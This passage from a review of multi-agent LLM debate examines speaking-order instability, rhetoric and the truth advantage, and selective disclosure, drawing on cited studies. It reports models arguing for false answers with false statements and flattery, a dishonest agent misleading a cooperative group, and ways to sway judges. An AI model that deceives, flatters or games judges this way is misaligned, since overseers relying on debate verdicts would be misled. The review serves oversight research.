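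Model judges didn't get the same benefit from voting. One experiment used panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and in half of the panels most of the copies were instructed to hold the wrong view. A weighted vote was right 52.5% of the time before the debate and 55.3% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring the copies to discuss the debate and agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges were also assigned different personalities, so it's unclear whether the variety of models or of personalities made the difference.

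## Speaking order and unstable outcomes

If a question has one right answer, a debate about it should reach the same answer whoever speaks first. When two runs differ only in speaking order and end in different answers, at least one answer is wrong. Someone who reads only one transcript can't tell that the other run ended differently.

### A test for instability

An outcome shows *instability* when something with no bearing on the truth, such as order or wording, changes it. To test for the effect of order, rerun the same debate with the same models, question and prompts, change only the order, and count how often the final answer changes. Some answers would change anyway, because a model's output is partly random, so the test also needs a count of the changes when the order stays the same. Let $F_\sigma$ be the final answer in order $\sigma$, $F'_\sigma$ the answer from a second run in that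 order, and $F_\tau$ the answer in a different order $\tau$. The instability due to order is then

$$I = P(F_\sigma \neq F_\tau) - P(F_\sigma \neq F'_\sigma).$$

Suppose reversing the speaking order changes the answers to 18 questions out of 100, and repeating the debate in the same order changes 7. Order then accounts for about 11 of the 18 changes.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this count because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. The studies below mostly report averages for each order, which can show that order matters but may understate how often it changes an answer.

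*Speaking order*, the order in which agents write their messages, is easy to confuse with *presentation order*, the order in which a reader sees the finished messages. Each agent sees the earlier messages, so changing the speaking order can change what the agents write, while changing the presentation order leaves the messages unchanged.

### The advantage of speaking first

Xu and colleagues varied the speaking order in the round-robin debates described earlier, which have three agents, four rounds and a final vote. Each team had one agent running a stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and two running the same weaker model, such as GPT-4o-mini or Llama 4 Scout. Pairing the two strong models with five weak ones gave ten combinations. Each team debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks twice, once with the strong agent speaking first and once with it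 speaking last.

To measure influence, Xu and colleagues first had each model answer the questions alone. They then looked at the debates, about 45% of the total, in which the weak and strong models had started with different answers and the group adopted one of the two. The strong model "prevailed" if the group adopted its answer.

| Benchmark | Strong agent prevailed: first / last | Accuracy: strong agent first / last |
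|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 82.2% / 63.1% | 75.0% / 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.7% / 53.6% | 60.7% / 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 81.1% / 45.2% | 54.0% / 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 81.4% / 73.3% | 85.5% / 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% / 58.8% | 68.8% / 66.4% |

Moving the strong agent changed accuracy by only 2.3 points, but it changed the final answer in at least about 9% of all debates, since the 21-point shift applied to 45% of the questions. Many of those changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one. Some teams were far less stable than the average. When Gemini 2.5 Flash debated two copies of the smaller Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA, it prevailed in 80% of disagreements when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. The strong model generally lost less influence when it was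 much better than the weak one.

One debate shows how a model that speaks late can lose a correct answer. The question asked what determines the standard dimensions of keys, the small metal pieces that lock a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two Flash-Lite agents spoke first and both chose the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave the same answer in its first message, and all three agents kept it to the end. The correct answer never appeared in the transcript, so no agent had the chance to consider it.

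That example also shows a weakness in the experiment. The two weak agents are copies of one model, so a strong agent that speaks last will usually see two matching answers, and pressure to agree with the majority may explain part of its loss. A strong agent that speaks first sees no other answers, and the next agent sees only one. Xu and colleagues did not test an order with the strong agent in the middle or a team of three different models. Either test would help separate the effect of going first from the effect of being outnumbered. Their result is good evidence that a capable agent should speak before a weaker pair, but weaker evidence that going first helps in itself.

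### A less agreeable strong agent

Xu and colleagues then tried to help the strong agent while still having it speak last. They gave it a personality low in agreeableness and told it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong evidence. The strong agent then prevailed in 68.4% of disagreements, up from 58.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. In the debate about keys, the strong agent kept its answer and criticised the others' reasoning, and both weak agents switched to the right answer in the next round.

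Making the strong agent *more* agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, a larger change than the gain from the opposite prompt. But giving the strong agent as much influence as possible wasn't the best policy either. When Xu and colleagues also made the weak agents highly agreeable, the strong agent prevailed even more often (71.4%), but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weak agents were sometimes right, and prompting them to give way presumably lost some of those answers.

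The personality prompt is useful mainly when the speaking order is fixed. Using it requires knowing which agent is stronger, and if the order can change, that agent can simply speak first, which scored slightly higher (68.8%) without any personality prompt.

### The advantage of being read last

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Ten copies of one model went through one round of all-to-all revision. The researchers varied only the order in which each agent's prompt listed the others' answers.

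Putting the right answers at the end of the list improved accuracy, often by a lot. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 70.4% in an ordinary debate to 81.8%, and on questions about geometric shapes from 64.8% to 76.0%. The gains were smaller for the more capable models. GPT-4o-mini improved by 3.2 and 4.0 points on the same two tasks and not at all on maths problems, and the larger Qwen-Plus didn't improve on the logic puzzles. Across the nine models tested, the gain ranged from zero to 24.4 points.

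A second experiment isolated the effect of position more clearly. For each of three questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 solutions with the right answer and 40 with a wrong one, then showed all 80 to Qwen2.5-7B in different orders. The table gives the share of its replies that were correct, using data from their 2025 preprint.

| Order of the 80 solutions | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
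|---|---|---|---|
| Right ones first, wrong ones last | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Alternating | 56% | 44% | 14% |
| Wrong ones first, right ones last | 94% | 100% | 78% |

The text was the same in every row, so only its order can explain such large differences. A few late messages could also undo many early ones. After 40 right solutions, between five and ten wrong ones cut accuracy to about half. With short lists, a single message could decide the outcome. On the first question, Qwen was right 100% of the time after reading one right solution, 6% after a wrong one followed it, 94% after another right one, and 4% after another wrong one.

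The experiment used three hand-picked questions and a small model, and it sorted 80 solutions in a way nobody normally would. It still clearly shows that a model can treat position as evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by placing a favoured agent last.

### Can both results be true?

The two findings are compatible if order acts at two different stages of a debate. An early speaker influences which answers later speakers put forward. Once several answers are in the transcript, a reader may give more weight to the last ones. Zhang and colleagues' agents all committed to an answer before reading any other agent's, so early speakers couldn't influence their initial answers. Xu and colleagues' last speaker had the most recent message in the transcript, but it had sometimes already abandoned its own answer without writing it down, so that answer couldn't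 benefit from being read last.

This explanation fits the debate about keys, but neither experiment tested it directly. The studies also used different models, tasks and team sizes, and only Xu and colleagues set a single strong agent against a matching pair. A better test would save the messages from a sequential debate and show them to a new reader in several orders. If the reader favoured whichever message came last, but the debate still favoured whoever spoke first when the speaking order changed, the same model would show both effects.

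Speaking later can also help when earlier messages contain information the speaker needs. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), agents with different preferences planned group trips, and each of 50 meetings ran three times so that every participant took each speaking position. When preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. The first speaker had to propose a trip without knowing what the others wanted, and most of its successful proposals came after it had asked them. When preferences were aligned, position made no significant difference.

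There is therefore no general rule that the first or last agent wins. A useful prediction must account for what information each agent has when it writes, how readily it concedes, and how the program arranges the messages for the next reader.

### Opinions and contests

Speaking order also matters on questions with no agreed answer, where an experiment can show that an outcome changed but not that it got worse. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed within one round in nearly 90% of disputes when Claude spoke first, but in only 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

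When the two models gave their verdicts independently, they agreed on 66% of the disputes. Reading Claude's verdict therefore seems to have made GPT-4.1 more likely to agree, while reading GPT-4.1's verdict may have made Claude less likely to. Any advantage from speaking first therefore depends on which model speaks second.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. The agents made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and made closing statements, while another model scored their attitudes from 1 to 7. Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on the average scores for abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the early rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when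 the Democrat did.

Most of this difference had disappeared by the closing statements. A long debate may therefore erase an early advantage, though the advantage would have no time to fade in a debate that ends after one or two rounds. Bandaru and colleagues put the neutral agent first in their main experiments so that neither partisan could set the tone. This was sensible for their purpose, but the Republican still always spoke before the Democrat.

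The advantage was more lasting in one-on-one contests. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) simulated arguments in which two agents took opposite sides of a controversial topic, such as whether museums should be free, and tried to convince each other. The study was mainly about insults, which some agents used, but it also recorded who started. The starting agent won 68% to 69% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B, and 58% to 62% with Mistral Small 24B.

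Starting was an advantage on both sides of the question, so better arguments on one side don't fully explain the result. When every debate produced a winner, changing who started moved a side's chance of winning by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the first argument acts as an anchor, or that models trained to please people give in too easily, but they didn't test either explanation.

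These debates had no judge, and one debater had to persuade the other. The advantage may not carry over to judged debates, and a study covered in the next section found that judges favoured the second speaker.

### Remedies for order effects

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | The first speaker's influence on the others' initial answers | Presentation order; differences in how readily models revise |
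| Running both orders | Reliance on one arbitrary order | Errors that occur in every order |
| Random order | A lasting advantage for one agent across many debates | Instability in each debate |
| Hidden identities | Deference to a named or familiar agent | Every effect of position |

Simultaneous turns best protect the independence of first answers, but they can create a different imbalance. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. Yet GPT-4.1 had readily followed Claude when speaking second. Simultaneous turns removed the first speaker's advantage but left one for the model least likely to change its verdict, which need not be the most accurate. Between 9% and 17% of these debates ended without agreement after four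 rounds.

Simultaneous turns also don't prevent presentation-order effects, which Zhang and colleagues found in simultaneous debates. A program can reduce the problem by shuffling the messages separately for each reader, so that no answer comes last in every prompt.

Running a two-agent debate in both orders doubles the computation, but it is the only one of these remedies that shows whether a particular answer is unstable. If the two runs disagree, the program can pass the question to a person or a reliable check. If they agree, the answer may still be wrong, because agents that share a mistake can repeat it in either order.

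Testing every speaking order takes six runs with three agents and 120 with five. Rotating the agents through the positions, as in *AI Tour Meeting*, takes only as many runs as there are agents, but it mostly keeps the same neighbours together. In the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, B never speaks directly after C. This can matter, because in three-way debates GPT-4.1 changed its verdict significantly more often when it spoke right after Claude.

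Random order requires no extra computation and is fair to the agents over many debates, but each user's result still depends on one randomly chosen order. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, random order was no more accurate than a fixed one. It can even lower accuracy if the stronger agent is known. Choosing at random between Xu and colleagues' two orders would give an average accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 68.8% for always letting the strong agent speak first.

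Zhang and colleagues also proposed using the bias instead of removing it. Since the right answer is unknown in practice, their program puts the answers that most agents share at the end of the list. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on logic puzzles from 87.2% to 89.2%, and that of a small DeepSeek model from 76.0% to 85.2%. But a plain vote among the DeepSeek model's samples scored 86.8%. Giving the majority the most persuasive position makes the debate behave more like a vote, so it's unlikely to help when only a minority has the right answer.

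Hiding identities addresses a different bias, which is deference to particular peers. In a few individual examples from *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), agents that knew who wrote each message sometimes deferred to a peer even after reaching the right conclusion themselves. Without identity cues, they paid more attention to whether the argument was sound. However, an anonymous message still has a position in the prompt. Shu's judges, described earlier, read one another's verdicts without names and in random order, and nearly all of their first-round changes still went towards the majority.

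Collecting the first answers independently, hiding the names and shuffling the messages for each reader are reasonable precautions for most peer debates. A sample of the debates is then worth rerunning, some with new shuffles and some with the old ones, to find out how much instability is left.

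## Rhetoric: when the better-argued side is wrong

A debater can gain an advantage from how it writes as well as from when it speaks. *Rhetoric* here means anything that makes a message more convincing without adding evidence, such as length, a confident tone, apparent expertise or the framing of the question.

Clear explanation persuades too, but it also makes a message easier to check. In the example about the hall, one agent might write "14 × 10 is 140 and 14 × 2 is 28, so there are 168 seats". Another might write that any experienced venue manager would recognise 148 as the correct figure. Either message could persuade a reader, but only the first includes working that the reader can check. Most real messages mix the two, and a longer answer may include a step the reader needed or just more words.

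Rhetoric can mislead cooperating agents. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopted wrong answers more often when they came with generic text that did not help solve the problem. Rhetoric matters more in judged debate, where training rewards whatever wins.

### What the truth advantage is

Judged debate can work even if rhetoric affects the judge, as long as there is a *truth advantage*, meaning that the side arguing for the true answer wins more often than an equally skilled opponent arguing for the false one. If two copies of a model debate many questions and each defends the true answer half the time, the copy defending the true answer should win more than 50% of the debates.

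A truth advantage can be real but too small to be useful. If the true side wins 55% of the time, the judge is wrong on 45% of the questions. The claim that the true side has an advantage also covers only debaters of equal skill. Suppose the true side wins 60% of the time at equal skill, and better rhetoric adds ten percentage points to a side's win rate. The true side then wins 70% of the time when it has the better rhetoric, but only 50% when its opponent does.

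### Arguing against one's own view

A debater defending a false answer may sincerely believe it rather than be lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured debaters' beliefs in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They put 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each question five times and treated the most frequent answer as the model's belief. They dropped every question where rewording changed at least one model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated these in pairs before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

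All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without knowing what that model believed, it rated the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions may explain both results. In debates with simultaneous turns, the judge's verdicts on a given question favoured the same position about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge tends to share the debaters' opinions, debaters will win more often when defending their own opinions, however well they argue.

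These questions had no right answers, so the experiment measured an advantage from believing one's side. A debater whose belief is false might have the same advantage. Debaters may also abandon their beliefs to win. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's, the model often chose to defend the judge's side.

They also compared simultaneous turns with debates in which the models spoke one after the other. In the sequential debates, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings, perhaps because that speaker had the last word.

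### True and false advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the truth advantage on questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered the questions, then discussed five of them by text message with an adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser had no opponent, so the setup is closer to consultancy than to debate. In the last of four experiments, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

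Human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for the true answer and 33% when arguing for the false one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% when arguing for the true answer and 63% when arguing for the false one. The gap is statistically significant for human advisers and narrowly misses significance for GPT-5 (p = 0.06). But the difference between the two gaps could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that arguing for the true answer helps models less than it helps people, or that it doesn't help models at all.

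The participants had started with the right answer on half of these questions. Based on the percentages, about 66% were right after talking to a person and about 58% after talking to GPT-5. GPT-5, the more persuasive adviser, may therefore have been less useful, although with about 130 participants in each group, this difference could also be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues also pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 disagreed with a participant. The models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% when arguing for false ones, a significant difference. The estimated advantage for true answers rose from about 1 percentage point among participants who were initially 50% confident to 17 points among those who were 90% confident, mainly because participants who were confident and right were hard to persuade otherwise.

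Much of the advantage of arguing for the truth therefore came from what the listener already knew. That is discouraging for oversight, where the judge often knows too little to be confident. It may also be why an opponent who could quote the story helped so much in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

Part of the models' advantage may come from their tendency to concede when assigned a false answer. Models abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Without these concessions, the pooled advantage falls just short of statistical significance. Training a model to win could discourage it from conceding, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

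Models used less maths and appealed less to general principles when arguing for false answers than for true ones. They also made false statements in 94% of those conversations, compared with 7% when arguing for true answers. An opponent could have challenged these statements, but there was none, so participants had to spot them themselves. Flattery was the best predictor of success. The odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high when a model's first message contained flattery, although the experiment didn't assign flattery at random.

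### Detective stories with shared evidence

In the study of cognitive biases mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal. Both could use the same facts but could not invent evidence. Each judge read one debate without having read the story.

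Every story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which a model rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to exploit a bias. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side.

| Bias | How the rewritten side argued | Shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | At greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
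| Anchoring | With familiar information moved, to exploit the weight of first impressions | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | In technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Overlooking fallacies | With faulty logic, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect is significant, but none of the separate effects is, and they differ too little to rank. The figure for verbosity is also hard to interpret, because people may be right to be persuaded by an extra reason.

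Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric selected to work on models. It is a poor estimate for ordinary debates but may be a reasonable one for debaters trained to win, since training selects for whatever persuades the judge.

The result doesn't contradict the truth advantage as defined above, because the experiment deliberately gave one side better rhetoric. In training, both debaters could learn the same tricks and the effects might cancel out, but the experiment included no debates in which both sides used them.

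The true side hardly won more often than the false one, which is a more direct problem for the truth advantage. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The average is 52%, about the same as guessing. The stories were difficult by design, since the innocent suspect was the one readers had found most suspicious, but difficult questions are the ones people need debate for.

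By the same figures, the first speaker won about 60% of the time, whereas the model judge in Carro and colleagues' debates favoured the second. But the same side always spoke first in each detective story. With only four stories, the culprit may have been easier to identify in the two where the accuser spoke first.

Recognising rhetoric may offer some protection. Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. However, all the judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side biased once they have rejected it.

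### A persuasive agent in a cooperative group

Peer debate is vulnerable in a different way, because agents treat their peers' arguments as sincere. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) found that one dishonest agent with coherent, confident arguments could lower a group's accuracy by 10% to 40%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect the group, and neither did simple defensive prompts. Access to retrieved documents could even make flawed arguments look more credible.

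This fits the earlier evidence on correlated errors, because new agents that read the same misleading message may make the same mistake. Another round gives a dishonest agent another chance to persuade the others. If the agents vote before they exchange messages, it has only its own vote.

A group could also try to give less weight to agents that merely sound confident, since stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness in Ji's panel. Another option is to look at the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens as it wrote, which it can't change just by sounding more assured.

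*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok et al., 2026) tested whether a model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, tracks the quality of its reasoning in debates about how to score essays. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a range of scores and another criticised its case, while GPT-5 mini rated the reasoning of both. The average correlation between token probabilities and these ratings was only 0.34 for the first agent and 0.18 for the critic. When one response had a serious failure, such as invented evidence, and another did not, the best measure of confidence ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the critic.

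Those figures are probably inflated, because Keramati and colleagues tried many measures and reported the strongest. They also compared confidence with another model's assessment of the reasoning, and have not yet reported whether confidence predicts correct answers. The weaker result for critics is still a reason for caution, because a critic's confidence would be most useful when its objection is hard to check.

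### Does training for persuasion improve reasoning?

One reply to these worries is that a debater can't persuade a sceptical judge for long without giving good reasons. If so, training for persuasion might teach more general skills than training on correct answers, which a model can partly memorise.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tested this idea by changing the debaters' prompts without training the models. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, including logic, flattery and deception. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family used the prompts in debates about stories the judge couldn't read. In each of 20 generations, the program discarded half of the prompts and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the prompts that won debates, and the other kept those that helped the judge reach the right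 answer.

Judges often gave more correct answers with prompts selected for accuracy than with prompts selected for persuasion on the questions used for selection. Their accuracy dropped on new questions, but by up to 13.9 points less with the persuasion prompts, which often matched or beat the accuracy prompts on those questions.

This support is weaker than it seems. Some of the tests used only three, five or ten new questions, and the benefit was clearest with few questions. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, selection for accuracy had a slightly smaller drop. A drop can also be small because accuracy was lower to begin with. The experiment measured how often the judge was right after reading a debate, so it didn't directly test whether the debaters had become better at reasoning.

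In the run Reedi and colleagues use as an illustration, logical prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two, so a shorter run would have looked more reassuring. The researchers advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

Prompting is also a fairly weak way to change a model. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning could make even small models significantly more persuasive, so results from debaters that were never trained to win may understate the problem. Judges may improve as well. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, so results from small or older judges may overstate the problem.

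### Word limits, quotations and instructions to check

Word limits are the simplest remedy. They stop a debater from winning by length, and Kenton and colleagues needed them to keep training from collapsing. But they don't prevent any other kind of rhetoric. In Reedi and colleagues' experiment, deceptive prompts overtook logical ones even though arguments were limited to 150 words.

Requiring quotes that a program checks, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, is more useful when the judge can't read the source. But the check confirms only that the words appear in the text, so a debater can still draw a bad conclusion from a real quote or leave out the passage that would refute it. In the detective stories, rhetoric changed verdicts even though both sides had to stick to the facts.

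Directing judges towards particular kinds of evidence may help. Among the judges who explained their verdicts in the detective study, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But these judges chose their own focus, and may have been more careful readers anyway. To test whether directing judges helps, an experiment would have to give the instruction to a random subset of them.

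General warnings seem to do little. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically about what it wrote. In their second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong in four consecutive conversations still persuaded 89% of participants in the fifth, when the discussion turned to a question they were unsure about.

Telling people the right answer after each conversation worked better. In the third experiment, which assigned this feedback at random, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of participants without feedback and 21% with it. Feedback had a similar effect when the adviser gave an answer without an argument, so people may have learned to distrust the source without getting better at spotting bad arguments. That distrust would be of limited use in a debate between two copies of one model, because it wouldn't help the judge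 choose between them.

Giving model judges more specific instructions looks promising. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write their criteria once per question and then apply them to every pair of answers. As a result, inconsistency when the two answers swapped places fell by 16.1%, and contradictions among a judge's rankings fell by 11.0%. Panels of different models were usually more consistent than their best member, while debate among copies of one model usually made judgments less consistent.

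A consistent judge can still be swayed by rhetoric, as one that always chose the longer answer would be. A better test is to take debates with known answers, rewrite one side to sound more expert or more confident without changing its evidence, and count how many verdicts change. As with speaking order, the results need to be compared with repeated judgments of the original debates. Rewriting the true side in some debates and the false side in others would show whether the judge is following the evidence or the style.

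## Selective disclosure: when opponents reveal everything and when they do not

A debater can mislead a judge without clever rhetoric, by saying only true things and leaving out those that would hurt their case. This is called *selective disclosure*. Economists have studied it since around 1980, mostly among sellers, companies and litigants. Their work helps predict when an opponent will reveal what a debater has left out.

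Suppose Alice is selling a used bicycle with a cracked frame, and a mechanic's report mentions the crack. If she has read the report and talks only about the new tyres, she is disclosing selectively. If she says the frame is sound, she is lying. If she says the bicycle is in "poor condition or better", she is being vague, because that is true of almost any bicycle. If she never opened the report, she has failed to notice the crack.

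A buyer who hears only about the tyres can't tell whether Alice hid the crack or didn't know about it. Her silence about a bad report is selective if she would have quoted a good one.

### How silence can give the answer away

In a *disclosure game*, an informed party may stay silent or be vague but can't say anything false, because the listener can check every statement. Milgrom analysed such a game between a salesman and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which Grossman published the same year.

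Suppose a judge has to set a price for Alice's bicycle. A mechanic's report values it at $0, $50 or $100, and each figure is equally likely. Alice has the report and wants the highest price she can get. The judge knows that she has it, but can read it only if she shows it. The judge sets the price at the bicycle's average worth, given what Alice has disclosed. Her silence then *unravels* in three steps:

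1. If Alice never showed the report, the judge would set the price at $50. With a $100 report she would do better by showing it, so she shows it.
2. Silence now means that the report says $0 or $50, so the judge would set the price at $25. With a $50 report she would again do better by showing it.
3. Only the $0 report is left, so if Alice stays silent, the judge sets the price at $0.

The judge now learns as much from Alice's silence as from the report itself. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium of the game. In an equilibrium here, each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the buyer can't choose to ignore a report that bears on the purchase. Vagueness doesn't help the salesman either, because if he reports only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer can infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

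Unravelling can happen without an opponent, but only if the judge knows that the report exists, knows what Alice wants, and takes her silence to mean that the report is as bad for her case as it could be.

### When silence is ambiguous

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, even when competitors could not use it. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information, and one who has some can pretend to have none.

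In the bicycle example, suppose that 40% of the time no mechanic has looked at the bicycle, so there is no report and the best estimate of its worth is $50. The other 60% divides equally among the three possible reports. If Alice hides only the $0 report, she is silent 60% of the time, and the judge's price for a silent seller is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 0}{0.4 + 0.2} = 33.3.$$

Alice still shows a $50 report, because $50 is more than $33.33. But with a $0 report she stays silent and gets $33.33 for a worthless bicycle. The judge understands what she is doing but can't correct for it. A seller who really has no report loses $16.67, because she can't prove she doesn't have one.

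Sometimes there is no limit to how much evidence a party could be hiding. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so however long a record the manager shows them, it may leave out an earlier and worse period.

The judge may also be unable to read everything. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a restaurant shows its best three reviews out of 40 and each gives five stars, a diner learns nothing about the other 37.

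Unravelling can also fail if the judge has only a few options, as Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. Suppose a report always exists, and the judge only approves or rejects the bicycle, approving it if its average worth is at least $40. If Alice never shows the report, the average is $50 and the judge approves every bicycle, including the worthless ones. Alice has no reason to show even a $100 report, because she can't do better than approval. A judge who rejected every silent seller could still force her to disclose a good report, so full disclosure is possible but not guaranteed. Judges in debates usually choose between two answers, so their decision is more like this one than like setting a price.

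### An opponent who holds the same evidence

Now Bob, who is buying the bicycle and wants the lowest price, also takes part. Whenever there is a report, he has it too and can show it to the judge. Alice shows it if the figure in it is $100, and Bob shows it if the figure is $0. If neither of them shows a report, either there isn't one or its figure is $50, and $50 is the right price in both cases.

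The table gives the price the judge sets in each situation. A *trusting* judge assumes that silence means there is no report, while a *sceptical* judge allows for the chance that someone is hiding one.

| Who can disclose | $100 report | $50 report | $0 report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, to a sceptical judge who knows there is a report | $100 | $50 | $0 | – |
| Alice, to a sceptical judge who isn't sure there is one | $100 | $50 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
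| Alice, to a trusting judge | $100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Alice and Bob, to either kind of judge | $100 | $50 | $0 | $50 |

With Bob present, the judge no longer has to work out what silence means. Bob gains by showing the report if the price is too high, and Alice does if it is too low. Even a judge who wrongly started from an estimate of $70 would be wrong only when there was no report, because Bob would show a $50 report.

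### When competition helps, and when it isn't enough

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that whether it does depends on how much the judge knows and how strongly the parties' interests conflict.

Competition may be unnecessary if the judge knows which facts matter and what each party wants, and draws the right conclusions from silence. Such a judge can get Alice to reveal everything without an opponent, as in the first row of the table.

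If the judge lacks the knowledge or the scepticism, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the information. Suppose Bob is a second seller who shares Alice's commission. Both want a high price, so both hide the $0 report, and a trusting judge sets the price at $50. Adding ten more sellers with the same interest would not change that price.

Competition can make up for an unsophisticated judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are when Bob is the buyer, or if the judge is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. For example, if a mediator dividing an inheritance makes a poor decision because a fact is missing, at least one heir would probably do better if the fact came out, and so has a reason to mention it. Milgrom and Roberts found that in other situations the judge needs both competing parties and a sophisticated scepticism about what they say.

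The argument that opponents reveal everything assumes that they have the same information. Suppose instead that the report always exists, but Alice and Bob each have an independent 60% chance of finding it. If the report says $0 and Bob hasn't found it, the judge hears nothing and sets the price at $50.

Bob's presence also changes what Alice discloses. Alone, she would get $33.33 by staying silent, so she would show a $50 report. With Bob there, her silence looks less suspicious, because he would have shown a $0 report if he had found it. The price after silence rises to $50, so Alice no longer gains by showing a $50 report. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove for a more general version of this game that each opponent discloses less than it would alone.

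The judge in the bicycle example still sets more accurate prices on average with Bob than without him, because Bob exposes many worthless bicycles that Alice would have hidden. But Kartik and colleagues show that for some decisions a judge would do better hearing from either side alone than from both.

### When disclosure has a cost

The main result of Kartik and colleagues is that adding a second party can leave the judge worse off, even if the two parties are opposed. This can happen when each party has its own separate evidence and disclosing it is a burden. A company may have to pay lawyers to prepare its documents, for instance, or reveal a trade secret.

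In the example, a judge initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. A supporter of the claim has evidence 80% of the time. Of that evidence, 30% is conclusive. The rest is partial and makes the claim either 70% or 30% likely. Disclosing any evidence hurts the supporter as much as raising the judge's belief by 36 percentage points would help.

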